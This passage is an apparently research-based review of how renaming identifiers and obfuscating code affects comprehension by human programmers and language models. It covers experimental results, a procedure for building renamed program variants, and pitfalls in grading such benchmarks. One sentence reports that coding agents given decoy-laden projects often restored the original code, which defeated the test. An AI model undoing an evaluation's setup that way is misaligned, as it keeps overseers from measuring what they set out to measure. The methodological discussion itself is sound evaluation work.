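Only the misleading version had a meaningful function name. The others, including the "original", had a placeholder such as `myFunct`, because a name like `bubblesort` would let students answer without reading the code. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns of the same problem with descriptive names. The study therefore gives no human baseline for a test that shows a model functions with their real names and then removes those names.

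The misleading version also replaced informative variable names with false ones and an uninformative function name with a false one, so the results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

The false names were also probably not very misleading. In the earlier example, `find_maximum` suggests a particular wrong answer, 9. A name picked at random, such as `smoothArea`, usually suggests no particular output, so researchers can't count how many wrong answers followed the names. The small pooled drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of names chosen to deceive.

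When the tool altered a function's control flow, it sometimes also rewrote ordinary numbers in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation. Some students answered "0x0" or "0x1", or wrote that they did not know. They may have been able to follow the rearranged steps but not understood the notation.

Many of the students were beginners. Fourteen had no experience with Python, sixteen had none with JavaScript, and five had none with either. On Python questions, students new to the language got 32% right, against 51% for those with up to a year's experience and 52% for those with more. On JavaScript questions, experience made little difference, with accuracy ranging from 25% to 30%. Across all versions, students answered 36.5% of questions correctly, so their results may understate the effect of names on stronger programmers.

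Le and colleagues, who later gave the same functions to models, use "experts" to mean the most experienced students, who were undergraduates reporting a year or more of experience. These students' accuracy rose from 40.5% (17 of 42 answers) with the original names to 55.6% (15 of 27) with misleading ones. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely on structure more than on names. However, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 39, so chance could account for it.

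### Fast and slow thinking, or just hard questions?

Nguyen and colleagues explain their results with the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their account, familiar names and patterns let people answer quickly, but when obfuscation removes or falsifies those cues, people do well only if they slow down and trace the code. The reversal under misleading names fits this explanation, since quick readers would be the ones who believed the names.

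But the students chose how long to spend. A quick wrong answer can come from a student who believes a false name or from one who gives up and guesses. Students who take longer may also be more conscientious, or better at tracing code, whatever the names are. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a short response time can reflect either expertise or guessing.

One example is their analysis of `fibfib`, a function that builds a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. The students had to find its value for an input of 14, which is 927. Only one of the twelve who saw the original or misleading version got it right. Others wrote 12 or 15, which are close to the input, or small numbers such as 3 and 5. Nguyen and colleagues see these as intuitive guesses by people who failed to switch to deliberate thinking. But finding the answer by hand takes at least a dozen sums, and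 the session allowed about six minutes per question. Some students may have understood the function but not wanted to do the arithmetic.

The theory can also fit almost any pattern of response times, because Nguyen and colleagues attribute quick correct answers to fluency, quick wrong answers to misplaced intuition, slow correct answers to deliberation and slow wrong answers to confusion. Some of the patterns they interpret rest on very few people. For Python with altered control flow, accuracy was 20% among the fastest answers, 64% among slow ones and 33% among the slowest. The 61 answers were split into five speed groups averaging about twelve each, so three or four students could account for the fall from 64% to 33%.

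A simpler explanation is that unfamiliar code takes longer to read, and that students differ in skill and patience. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by assigning time limits at random. If people who think fast fall for misleading names, a short limit should hurt performance more with misleading names than with neutral ones.

### Renaming as protection for whole programs

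Software companies rename identifiers to make their products harder to copy or tamper with, and security researchers have tested how well this works. *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students acting as attackers. The students worked on a car-racing game and a chat program, each just over 1,000 lines of Java. In the first two experiments, each student was to work on one program with its original identifiers and the other with random names for its classes, data fields and operations.

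The students could run the programs and use a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its values. They answered two questions about each program, such as how wide the entrance to the refuelling area was in pixels. They then made two changes, such as stopping the car from using up fuel, and the researchers ran tests to check them.

| Task and group | Correct with original names | Correct with random names | Average minutes per correct answer, original / random |
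|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 10 Master's students | 11 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 7.4 / 19.0 |
| Questions, 22 PhD students | 23 of 38 | 27 of 44 | 4.8 / 12.5 |
| Changes, 10 Master's students | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 / 14.8 |
| Changes, 22 PhD students | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 / 9.9 |

Random names did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers to the questions, but correct answers took more than twice as long. Success at making the changes fell significantly in both groups, from 86% to 53% when the groups are combined, a drop of about 32 points. A 30-point loss after renaming can therefore be within the human range. People lost that much when modifying a thousand-line program, though the pooled data show no loss that large when they traced a function of fewer than 15 lines.

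The students' comments suggest why. Those who found the renamed programs difficult mainly had trouble finding the right piece of code, and few had trouble after that. A name such as `fuel` helps the reader find code in a large program, but in a function that fits on one page there is nothing to search for, and names mostly help the reader remember what each value is.

This may also explain why Ceccato's group and Nguyen's disagree about which obfuscation is worse. In a third experiment, Ceccato and colleagues tested opaque predicates, conditions that always give the same result but look as if they might not, which let an obfuscator add branches of false code that never run. The additions roughly tripled the length of the programs, yet 16 Master's students were about as successful as with the clear code, although correct changes took longer (8.6 minutes against 5.6). Running the program shows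 which branches are real. Nguyen and colleagues' students could not do that, and their whole task was to follow every step, so it makes sense that altered control flow appeared to hinder them more than new names did.

Regano and colleagues tested flattening on students who were looking for a planted bug in C programs. When the code had one of two kinds of flattening, 64% to 88% of students found the bug, depending on the program. When it had both, 33% to 62% did. The length of the obfuscated code predicted success almost as well as the combination of program and obfuscation did, so some of the harm from flattening may come from having more to read. For example, the flattened `count_rises` above has 23 lines, and the original has 10.

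These security experiments suggest that obfuscation reduces the advantage of skilled programmers, whereas the "experts" improved under misleading names. An earlier paper on the first two experiments, *The Effectiveness of Source Code Obfuscation* by Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, found signs that renaming narrowed the gap between students with high and low exam grades, but the result was not significant (p = 0.074). Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues (2018) partly repeated the work with 66 students in *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*. Experienced programmers generally understood more, but obfuscation considerably reduced their lead. If the same holds for output prediction, a baseline from skilled programmers would start higher than the students' 40% and fall further.

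## Building renamed versions of a program that behave the same

Experiments on programmers mostly compared full words with abbreviations or single letters. Tests on models use a wider range of names, including some with no close counterpart in those experiments. The table shows seven kinds of change to the `count_rises` function, starting with names that keep the original meaning and ending with names that contradict it.

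| Change | `count_rises` | `prices` | `rises` | `previous` | `price` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | `tally_increases` | `costs` | `increases` | `prior` | `cost` |
| Abbreviations | `cnt_rs` | `prcs` | `rs` | `prev` | `prc` |
| Neutral names | `func1` | `var1` | `var2` | `var3` | `var4` |
| Confusable names | `lIlIl` | `lIIll` | `lIlll` | `llIIl` | `llIll` |
| Words from an unrelated field | `suture_artery` | `plasma` | `femur` | `insulin` | `retina` |
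| Names from a donor program | `remove_vowels` | `text` | `result` | `vowels` | `letter` |
| The program's own names, shuffled | `count_rises` | `rises` | `prices` | `price` | `previous` |

### How to generate each kind of name

Replacing names with synonyms shows how much answers change when the wording is different but the meaning is nearly the same. Shen and colleagues chose synonyms by looking for names that CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code, represents similarly. A tester should check the results by hand, because opposites such as `first` and `last` appear in similar contexts, so CodeBERT may represent them similarly too. The closest human experiment is Schankin and colleagues' comparison of compound names with shorter ones, but the shorter names were also vaguer.

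Abbreviated names test whether a reader can recover the full word. Lawrie, Hofmeister and Scanniello's groups used them in their experiments. A tester should fix one rule for shortening words and report it. Shortening can also make names look alike, as with `prcs` and `prc` in the table. Shen and colleagues did not include abbreviations, and neither did Le and colleagues in *When Names Disappear*, although people's reactions to abbreviations are comparatively well studied.

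Neutral names only remove information, and a program can generate them by numbering the functions and variables in order of appearance. In experiments with human programmers, Hofmeister's group and Avidan and Feitelson used letters of the alphabet as neutral names, and Nguyen and colleagues included a neutral version in their output-prediction experiment. They describe their neutral names as almost indistinguishable, since Python names such as `var_bc5a` differ only in their last four characters. Their human baseline for neutral names therefore includes some of the difficulty of confusable names.

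Confusable names are easy to generate from different sequences of `l` and `I`. Neither these nor neutral names indicate a variable's purpose, so comparing the two shows the effect of making variables harder to tell apart. No experiment on people has a close equivalent, and the comparison would be awkward anyway, because people confuse `l` and `I` by their appearance, while a language model reading text receives them as different characters. If a model has trouble with these names, it is more likely because they are rare or because of how the model divides them into pieces.

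Names can be replaced with real words from a field unrelated to the program. Le and colleagues used medical terms such as `glucagon_d6`. The closest equivalent in studies of human programmers is Nguyen and colleagues' "misleading" version. A tester should avoid replacing `prices` and `price` with a pair like `enzymes` and `enzyme`, because the plural and singular would still hint that one variable holds an item from the other.

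A donor program supplies a set of names that belong together. Shen and colleagues took names from a randomly chosen piece of code and assigned them by kind and order of appearance. The donor in the table removes vowels from a text. Its function name replaces `count_rises`, its parameter replaces `prices`, and its three local variables replace the original program's three. Researchers can then check whether a model's answers move towards what the donor does. Nguyen and colleagues drew names from large pools, one for function names and one for variable names in each language, so their students never saw one program's names on another.

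A name taken at random from another function can be implausible. A reader can tell immediately that `remove_vowels` is the wrong name for a function that takes a list of numbers, whereas `find_maximum` would be plausible. Names chosen by hand can also suggest a particular wrong answer. Le and colleagues give the example of calling a function that adds numbers `compute_max`. The closest evidence from human programmers comes from Avidan and Feitelson's study, in which the parameter names in `replaceChars` happened to lead two developers to the same mistaken reading.

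In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues measured how far their misleading names departed from the originals. They calculated the average distance between the embeddings of the old and new names, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, then subtracted the distance for neutral names. The result can show that the new names mean something different, but not that they suggest a wrong output.

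Shuffling gives a program's own names to the wrong variables. Shen and colleagues used it only in exploratory work, and it has no close counterpart in the experiments on people. In the running example, `prices` and `rises` change places, as do `previous` and `price`:

```python
def count_rises(rises):
    if len(rises) == 0:
        return 0
    prices = 0
    price = rises[0]
    for previous in rises:
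        if previous > price:
            prices = prices + 1
        price = previous
    return prices
```

The function still counts rises, but the condition now reads as if it counted falls. Each word occurs as often as before (`prices` and `rises` four times each, `previous` and `price` three times each), so a change in the answers can't be due to new vocabulary. An input such as `[9, 7, 5, 6, 4, 3]`, which has one rise and four falls, makes the wrong reading easy to detect.

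### From the original to a checked copy

Renaming by find-and-replace is unsafe because changing `price` to `var4` would also turn `prices` into `var4s`. A safer procedure has six steps.

1. Parse the program. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which records how the parts fit together and distinguishes names from comments and quoted text. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, used a Python library that also preserves comments and layout, so that these do not change along with the names.

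2. Find the bindings and scopes. A binding connects a name to the thing it stands for, and its scope is the part of the program where that connection holds. Two functions may each have a variable called `total`, and the tester can rename one without touching the other.

3. Choose which names are eligible. These are names that the supplied code defines and that nothing outside it relies on. In the running example, that rules out only `len`.

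4. Replace each name without capturing another. Capture happens when a new name already has a meaning at the place where it is used. Renaming `prices` to `len` would produce `len(len)`, and Python would stop with an error because a list is not a function. Shuffling also needs care. If the tester first changes `prices` to `rises` and then changes `rises` to `prices`, the two variables merge. Making all the replacements in one pass avoids this.

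5. Compare the two syntax trees. They should be identical apart from the names, and each original binding should correspond to exactly one new one. The second requirement is necessary because a tree with `return var3` has the same shape as one with `return var2`. In one of their experiments, Shen and colleagues checked both the number of places where each name occurred and whether the versions differed only by consistent renaming.

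6. Run both versions on the same inputs. The tester should compare returned values, errors, printed text and any changes to the inputs themselves. The choice of inputs matters. The faulty version with `return var3` gives the last number in the list, which happens to be correct for `[0, 1]` and `[0, 1, 2, 3]`.

These checks are worth doing because published tools often change a program's behaviour by mistake. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) checked 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations for C and C++ by hand and found that 23 changed what the code did.

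Running a program can reveal errors but can't rule them out. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, applied each of 14 transformations wherever it would fit in three Python projects. All of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same results as before. They call this evidence rather than proof, because it depends on what the tests cover. Honarvar and colleagues used a narrower check. For security puzzles in which the solver must recover a secret, they confirmed that a reference solution still worked on each new version. This shows that the puzzle can still be solved, but not that the program behaves the same on other inputs.

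In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) renamed specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. They checked the renamed versions with a stronger tool, a program that explores every state a small version of the system can reach. Only 111 of the 146 specifications passed the checks. Testers should report such losses, since programs that are hard to rename safely may differ from the rest in other ways.

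The researchers also tested a related checker on 105 deliberately altered specifications, and it rejected all of them. Someone testing ordinary code can do the same by changing a `>` to `>=` and checking that the chosen inputs reveal the change.

### When a name affects what the program does

Some names are part of a program's behaviour. In Python, a caller can pass a list using the parameter's name, as in `count_rises(prices=[4, 7])`. If the tester renames the parameter to `var1` without changing this call, the program fails. The tester can update every such call when all of them are in the supplied code, but should not rename the parameters of a library function that other people use.

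Programs can also inspect their own names, an ability called reflection. For example, a function with the parameters `prices` and `rises` might return `json.dumps(locals())`, which turns its local names and values into text such as `{"prices": [4, 7], "rises": 1}`. After renaming, the text would contain `var1` and `var2` instead. Renaming can also change what a program does when it uses its names as labels in stored files, databases or messages to other software.

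Frameworks call a programmer's code at set points and often find it by name. For example, a testing framework may run only methods whose names begin with `test`. Mahmud and colleagues point to Pydantic, a Python library in which the names inside a class define the data it accepts. With such software, even adding an unused variable or method can change behaviour. The researchers left code unchanged wherever they couldn't establish that an edit was safe.

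The names a tester most often has to keep are those visible to other programs, and these often describe a function's purpose well. Results from large projects may therefore understate the effect of removing every informative name.

### Other things that change with the names

Language models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, so two names of the same length can contain different numbers of tokens. Bisharat and colleagues gave each random name the same length as the original, because layout affects meaning in TLA+. Even so, the average specification grew from 1,457 tokens to 1,630. Some of the models they tested had a limit on answer length and reached it slightly more often after renaming. The same could happen to a reasoning model that repeats long variable names while working through a program.

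*TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) offers a way to separate this effect from a change in meaning by altering only the style of names, for example turning `sortedLst` into `sorted_lst`. The words stay the same, but one family of models divides the first version into `sorted`, `L` and `st` and the second into `sorted` and `_lst`. Across nine models, about 9% of answers switched between right and wrong after these changes. The models always gave their most probable answer, so the switches were not due to random sampling.

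For the largest model in each of three families, about 11% of answers switched when at least one name had split differently, compared with 7% to 8% when none had. This suggests that the splitting matters, although programs with more names are more likely to contain one that splits differently, and answers about them may be less stable for other reasons. Because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, each of the six style changes moved average accuracy by less than one percentage point. The tasks were repairing, summarising and translating code, so the figures may differ for output prediction. Still, a tester who counts changes in individual answers should include a version in which only the style of the names changes.

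New names may also be rarer than the originals. A model has probably seen `var1` many times in training and `lIIll` hardly ever, so a worse result with `lIIll` could reflect unfamiliarity. Real words from another program avoid most of this problem. Bisharat and colleagues added a version with new but meaningful names and found that scores were about the same as with random names. That result is hard to interpret because their grading marked many correct answers wrong under either kind of name.

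The effect on length also depends on the original code. Le and colleagues found in *When Names Disappear* that the median variable name had about two characters in one collection of competition programs and about eight in a collection of more ordinary classes. Replacing names with `var1` therefore makes most of the competition programs longer and the ordinary classes shorter.

#### Comments, descriptions and answer keys

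Text around the code can still contain the old names. For output prediction, the simplest remedy is to remove comments and docstrings (descriptions stored inside a function) from every version, including the original. Other tasks need a description, and replacing names in it automatically can damage it. When Bisharat and colleagues replaced every matching word, "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" became "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm", and an ordinary "the" became "Zwk".

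They settled on a rule that always replaced names the checker would look for, left lowercase words and module names alone, and replaced the rest. This prevented damage to 45 descriptions, but it also left 91% of the ordinary words connected with the renamed identifiers in the text as clues. Shen and colleagues changed a description only where it contained the exact name of the function, which happened in 2 of 600 cases.

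Grading can depend on names too. In 78 of Bisharat and colleagues' 111 tasks, the checker required a name that the description never mentioned. A model might guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK` but could not guess its replacement, `Octvcq`. They could also grade 90 of the tasks by behaviour. On those tasks, renaming appeared to lower Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.4 percentage points under the checker. When they graded the same answers by behaviour, the drop was 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. A renamed program therefore needs tests and an answer key that don't require names the model has never seen.

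#### Which names change

Functions, parameters and local variables need to be renamed separately because a function's name often summarises the whole program. Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time and scored the models' summaries by their word overlap with reference summaries. The score was 16.8 when they changed a function name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. Function names had the largest effect even though they appeared only about once per program, compared with two or three times for the others.

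A tester can separate these effects by making four versions of the program, one that renames only the function, one only the parameters, one only the local variables, and one everything. In a longer program, the tester should also record how many names changed and how often they appear, because a larger effect might just reflect a larger edit.

### Hiding the names of library functions

Ordinary renaming leaves calls to outside functions as they were. In the running example, `len` gives little away, but a call to `sort` or `sqrt` can reveal much of a program's purpose. Shen and colleagues dealt with this by adding a line that gives the outside function a new local name. Applied to the neutral version of the example, their method would produce something like this:

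```python
def func1(var1):
    var5 = len
    if var5(var1) == 0:
        return 0
```

The rest of the function stays the same. The program still calls `len`, but uses the name `var5` to do so. This doesn't remove the clue, because a reader can look up `var5` in the line above.

It also adds code, which could itself affect a model. Shen and colleagues therefore made a control version, in which they inserted a similar block that did nothing and left the outside names where they were. In the example, the block might be the unused line `var5 = abs`.

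On the original programs, useless code alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions from 78% to 64%. Without the control, this loss would have looked like an effect of hiding names. The other three models lost less than one point. Moving the outside names lowered all four models' accuracy by a further two to four points compared with neutral names plus useless code. Shen and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence because the two kinds of added code are similar but not identical.

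### Edits that change the work of tracing

Renaming is common in research on code models. *Auto-SPT* (2025) lists 11 earlier works that used behaviour-preserving edits, and ten of them renamed variables. An influential early example is ReCode, a 2022 test of models that write code, which is reprinted as a chapter of Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026). ReCode changed docstrings and function names as well as the code itself. In one example, a model completed a function correctly until the researchers changed the function's name. The models it tested are now several generations old, so ReCode is useful mainly for its methods.

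Current tests use many of the same edits. *SCRBench* (2026) takes its renaming and dead code (code that never runs) from an earlier collection of edits, which also includes swapping operands and turning `for` loops into `while` loops. Some of these edits make a program harder to follow than others do.

| Edit | In the running example | Effect on someone tracing it |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `price` becomes `var4` | Same steps and same number of values to remember |
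| Swapping a comparison | `price > previous` becomes `previous < price` | Same steps in a different form |
| Adding dead code | A branch that runs only if `len(prices) < 0` | One more condition to check and rule out |
| Rewriting the loop | A `while` loop with a counter `i` | One more value to remember and update on every pass |
| Flattening the control flow | The version with `state` shown earlier | 15 passes through the outer loop instead of 6, and two more values to remember |

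A model that does worse after flattening may have lost a familiar pattern or made a mistake in the extra steps. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues found that models were less accurate on flattened Python functions with more states to track. The relationship was weak, and functions that need more states were probably more complicated to begin with, but the result is consistent with the extra steps causing some of the errors. Renaming avoids this ambiguity because it adds no steps.

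Honarvar and colleagues inserted dead code, in the form of loops and conditions complicated enough that it was hard to tell that they never ran. Some contained names from the original program, so they added misleading clues as well as length. Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents, which are models that can search and edit a project. They added unused methods named after terms in the bug report, so an agent searching for one of those terms would also find useless code.

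They also had to limit how many files received these decoys, because otherwise agents often noticed the changes and restored the original project, which defeated the purpose of the test. A model without an agent's tools can't undo the changes, but it may still recognise strange names as a sign that someone has altered the code and read more carefully.

To compare edits fairly, a tester needs versions that differ by one edit at a time. Honarvar and colleagues built 24 versions of each puzzle, including the original, and arranged them as a tree in which each version adds one transformation to the one before it. They could then measure the effect of inserting loops both in code with its original names and in renamed code. They also limited the insertions in the version that combined different kinds of added code, so that it was about as long as a version with only one kind.

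## Choosing a task whose answer does not depend on names

A tester can rename a program correctly and still ask an unfair question about it, because some questions depend on information that was only in the names. One way to check a task is to imagine a reader who knows the programming language and its libraries, never makes a mistake, and sees only the renamed code. If this reader could still determine the answer, a model that gets it wrong has missed something in the code. If not, the model may have failed only because the renaming removed the answer.

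A perfect reader of the neutral version of the running example can predict its output and say that `func1` counts how often a value is larger than the one before it, but cannot tell that the values are prices. Output prediction is therefore a behaviour task, one whose answer depends only on what the program does. "What does this function do?" is also a behaviour task, unless the grader expects the word "prices", which makes it an intent task.

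Even a behaviour task fails the check if some of the code is missing. If `func1` called a function defined in another file, nobody could be sure of the result, though a descriptive name might help a reader guess it. Shen and colleagues note that such gaps are common in CodeSearchNet, the collection of functions they used for three of their four main tasks.

### Summaries of ordinary classes and contest solutions

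Le and colleagues open *When Names Disappear* with a Python class that implements Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers the squares of a grid while avoiding hidden mines. With the original names, which include `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how it is set up, played and won. After renaming, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game.

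A perfect reader who knew Minesweeper might still recognise the game from the distinctive way the code counts neighbouring cells, so GPT-4o's failure was at least partly a failure to recognise something familiar. Business rules are often harder to recover. Suppose a shop's program multiplies a price by 0.85 whenever a variable called `is_employee` is true. Once that variable is renamed `var3`, a reader can't tell from the code that this is a staff discount.

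Le and colleagues then compared summaries of two kinds of code. ClassEval contains classes like those in ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after renaming.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval, single methods | ClassEval, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4 → 70.1 | 65.9 → 44.6 | 87.3 → 58.7 |
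| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 87.2 → 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 87.7 → 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5 → 78.2 | 56.0 → 48.1 | 86.2 → 66.4 |

On whole classes, the four models scored within 1.5 points of one another with the original names and up to 18 points apart without them. Removing the names lowered GPT-4o's score by 28.6 points on whole classes but only 3.3 on the contest solutions.

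Contest programmers tend to use names like `a` and `n`, so renaming them removes little information. The purpose of their code is also often visible in its steps. One function in LiveCodeBench compares the characters at matching distances from the two ends of a string and writes the smaller one in both places. Le and colleagues found that models summarised the function as making a palindrome whichever names it had. Since contest code has both less informative names and more recognisable algorithms, the comparison can't show how much each contributes to the smaller drop.

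### What the judge was asked to reward

GPT-4o also graded the summaries, scoring from 1 to 5 how well each one matched a reference summary. The grading prompt that Le and colleagues print contains both summaries but not the code, so GPT-4o couldn't check whether a line-by-line account of a renamed class was accurate. If the reference included the word "Minesweeper" and the account didn't, the account would lose marks even if every statement in it was true.

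Another weakness is that GPT-4o graded its own summaries as well as those of the other models, and a model may score writing higher when it resembles its own. That could distort the ranking of the models, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's large drop, since GPT-4o gave its own summaries of renamed classes the lowest average score of the four.

A more lenient standard can make renaming look almost harmless. Fang, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, asked models to explain JavaScript programs that they had obfuscated in five ways. GPT-4's explanations counted as correct 87% of the time. The simplest method, which replaced names and also made the layout harder to read, reduced accuracy only slightly. Here too, GPT-4 judged the answers by comparing two descriptions without seeing the code, but it only had to decide whether they implied "roughly similar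 functionalities". The reference descriptions were GPT-4's own explanations of the original programs. Four students had checked these references against the code, but using them may still have favoured GPT-4's later answers.

The two studies used different programs, so grading may not explain all of the difference between them. Still, a tester who uses summaries should decide in advance whether a correct description of the code's behaviour is enough. If it is, the reference should contain only what a reader can learn from the renamed code, such as "counts how often an item is larger than the one before it", and the grader should see the code.

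### Four tasks in which good names help

Shen and colleagues tested models on four tasks, using code with its original names, neutral names, or misleading names taken from an unrelated program. The models had to decide whether a description matched a function, find the function that best fitted a description, summarise a function in one sentence, or complete a function from its opening lines. The table gives the results for the larger models on three of these tasks, in the order original / neutral / misleading.

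| Model | Matching (% correct) | Summarising (word overlap, out of 100) | Completing (% passing tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 / – / 57.2 | 18.8 / 15.0 / 12.8 | 66.9 / 65.4 / 55.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 / 79.7 / 67.9 | 17.8 / 14.4 / 13.7 | 88.2 / 83.9 / 73.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 94.0 / 87.6 / 70.6 | 17.8 / 15.3 / 13.7 | 62.2 / 58.3 / 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 / 85.3 / 73.1 | 19.9 / 15.9 / 14.6 | 86.2 / 89.4 / 57.5 |

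One figure is missing because the paper gives two different values for it, 67.6% and about 71.5%. All these models are old by late-2026 standards. The results show how the choice of task affects a naming test, but not how large the effects are in current models.

In the matching task, half the descriptions were correct and half came from random other functions. With the original names, no model accepted a wrong description. Most of the accuracy lost after renaming came from models rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of the correct ones with original names, 59.5% with neutral names and 39.2% with misleading names. Even a perfect reader might hesitate to accept a correct description that mentions prices, because nothing in `func1` confirms that detail.

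When GPT-4o-mini instead had to choose the better of two descriptions, it scored 99.0% with both original and neutral names. Choosing between two is easier than judging one alone, but the result suggests that renaming made the model less likely to confirm a description, and that it could still identify which one fitted.

In **search**, the score depends on where the correct function appears in a ranked list. First place earns 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, and the average is multiplied by 100. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 scored 91.5 with original names, 72.2 with neutral names and 47.2 with misleading ones. CodeBERT, a much smaller model, scored 93.1, 72.8 and 37.1. Descriptions often contain the same words as the names, so renaming removes an obvious and legitimate way of finding the right function.

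**Summarising.** Shen and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. If the longest shared sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). Suppose the reference for the running example is "Count how often the price rises". With the original names, a model might write "Count the price rises", which shares four words with the reference and scores 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8. With neutral names, it might write "Count how often a number exceeds the one before it". This summary describes the code more precisely and also shares four words with the reference, but it scores 2 × 4 / (6 + 10) = 0.5.

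An exploratory experiment in the same paper gives a stronger reason for caution. When the researchers put every word and symbol of the programs in random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 15.0, the same as for intact programs with neutral names. Scrambled code can't be followed, but a summary can still earn this score by mentioning the right topic, so a score on this scale is weak evidence that a model has followed a program.

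**Completing.** Hidden tests judged the finished function, which makes this look like a behaviour task. But the model had to infer what the function should do, and its opening lines may not settle that. With neutral names, the running example might begin:

```python
def func1(var1):
    if len(var1) == 0:
        return 0
    var2 = 0
    var3 = var1[0]
```

The rest of the function could count rises, count falls or do something else. If the function were called `find_maximum`, a programmer could reasonably complete it by finding the maximum, but that code would fail the tests. The losses of 11 to 29 points under misleading names may therefore include many reasonable answers. Neutral names had much less effect, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even improved with them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the operations in the opening lines still provided enough guidance.

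They acknowledge that all four tasks can legitimately reward the use of names, so a drop in score is not enough to show that a model relies on names too much. They therefore also checked whether wrong answers moved towards the donor program's meaning, and added a task that could be solved without the names.

### Types that the code settles

A variable's type is the kind of value it holds, such as a whole number, text or a list. In the running example, `rises` must be a whole number whatever its name is, because it starts at 0 and the loop only adds 1. The type of `prices` is less certain. It could be a list of numbers, but the function would also accept text, because Python can compare letters.

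For their control task, Shen and colleagues used an automatic check to select 317 variables like `rises` from 217 Python projects. They removed comments and other direct statements of type, then asked models to choose among 15 types. They showed each variable with its original name, a placeholder, and a real name associated with a different type.

| Model | Original name | Neutral name | Misleading name |
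|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

Renaming changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points relative to the original names, and none of these changes was significant. The only significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did better with misleading names than with neutral ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the names misled it.

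The effect may be smaller in this experiment because the edit was smaller or the questions were easier, so the result does not show that names hardly matter once the code settles the answer. The experiment changed only one variable in each program, whereas the four main tasks changed every eligible name. Most of the variables also had simple types that the models nearly always got right.

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found far larger losses on a task about types whose answer is fully determined. The researchers took 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict rules about types. The model had to work out each function's type from its code and the types of everything it used. The researchers then replaced all the names, including operators such as `+` and types such as `Int`.

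A perfect reader could work out the types without meaningful names. If `f2` turns a `T1` into a `T2`, and `f1` turns a `T2` into a `T3`, then applying `f2` and then `f1` must turn a `T1` into a `T3`. But renaming lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 90.4% to 55.9%, and GPT-4o's from 84.6% to 38.1%.

The models may have remembered the types of many of the original functions, which are among the most widely used in Haskell. Renaming made that memory harder to use and also forced the models to work in an unfamiliar notation. Extra reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 21 points on the renamed functions, compared with 5 on the originals. This is consistent with the renamed code still containing enough information to work out the answers. A task can pass the perfect-reader check and still produce a large drop in scores. Missing information can't be the cause of that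 drop, but reliance on memory, unfamiliar notation and weak reasoning all could be.

Behaviour also determines a variable's role, the job it does in a program. Sajaniemi's 2002 classification of roles includes the "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value found so far. In the misleading version of the running example, the name `maximum` suggests this role, but the loop uses the variable only to count. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise such roles from the internal activity of five models. They measured how often a classifier ranked a variable with a given role above one without it, where 50% is chance. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%. However, other names and comments stayed in place, and a model may hold information about a role without using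 it in an answer.

### Finding a defect

People in naming experiments have often had to find a defect, which means comparing what the code does with what it was supposed to do. Hofmeister and colleagues illustrate this with a login function that looks up a stored username and password but then compares the password the user typed with the stored username. The mistake is visible in `password == user`, but when letters replace the full names, the comparison becomes `p == u1`. A careful reader might suspect a mistake because the program never uses the stored password, `p1`, but nothing proves that the programmer intended something else.

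A statement of purpose solves this problem. Like Hofmeister's group, Schankin and colleagues put one above every version of their code. They described one class as converting between names written like `text_in_notation` and `textInNotation`. The faulty line made the first letter of each later word lower case instead of upper case. Readers could tell that this was wrong under either set of names. More descriptive names made no detectable difference to the number of failed attempts, although the researchers had already excluded anyone who needed more than three.

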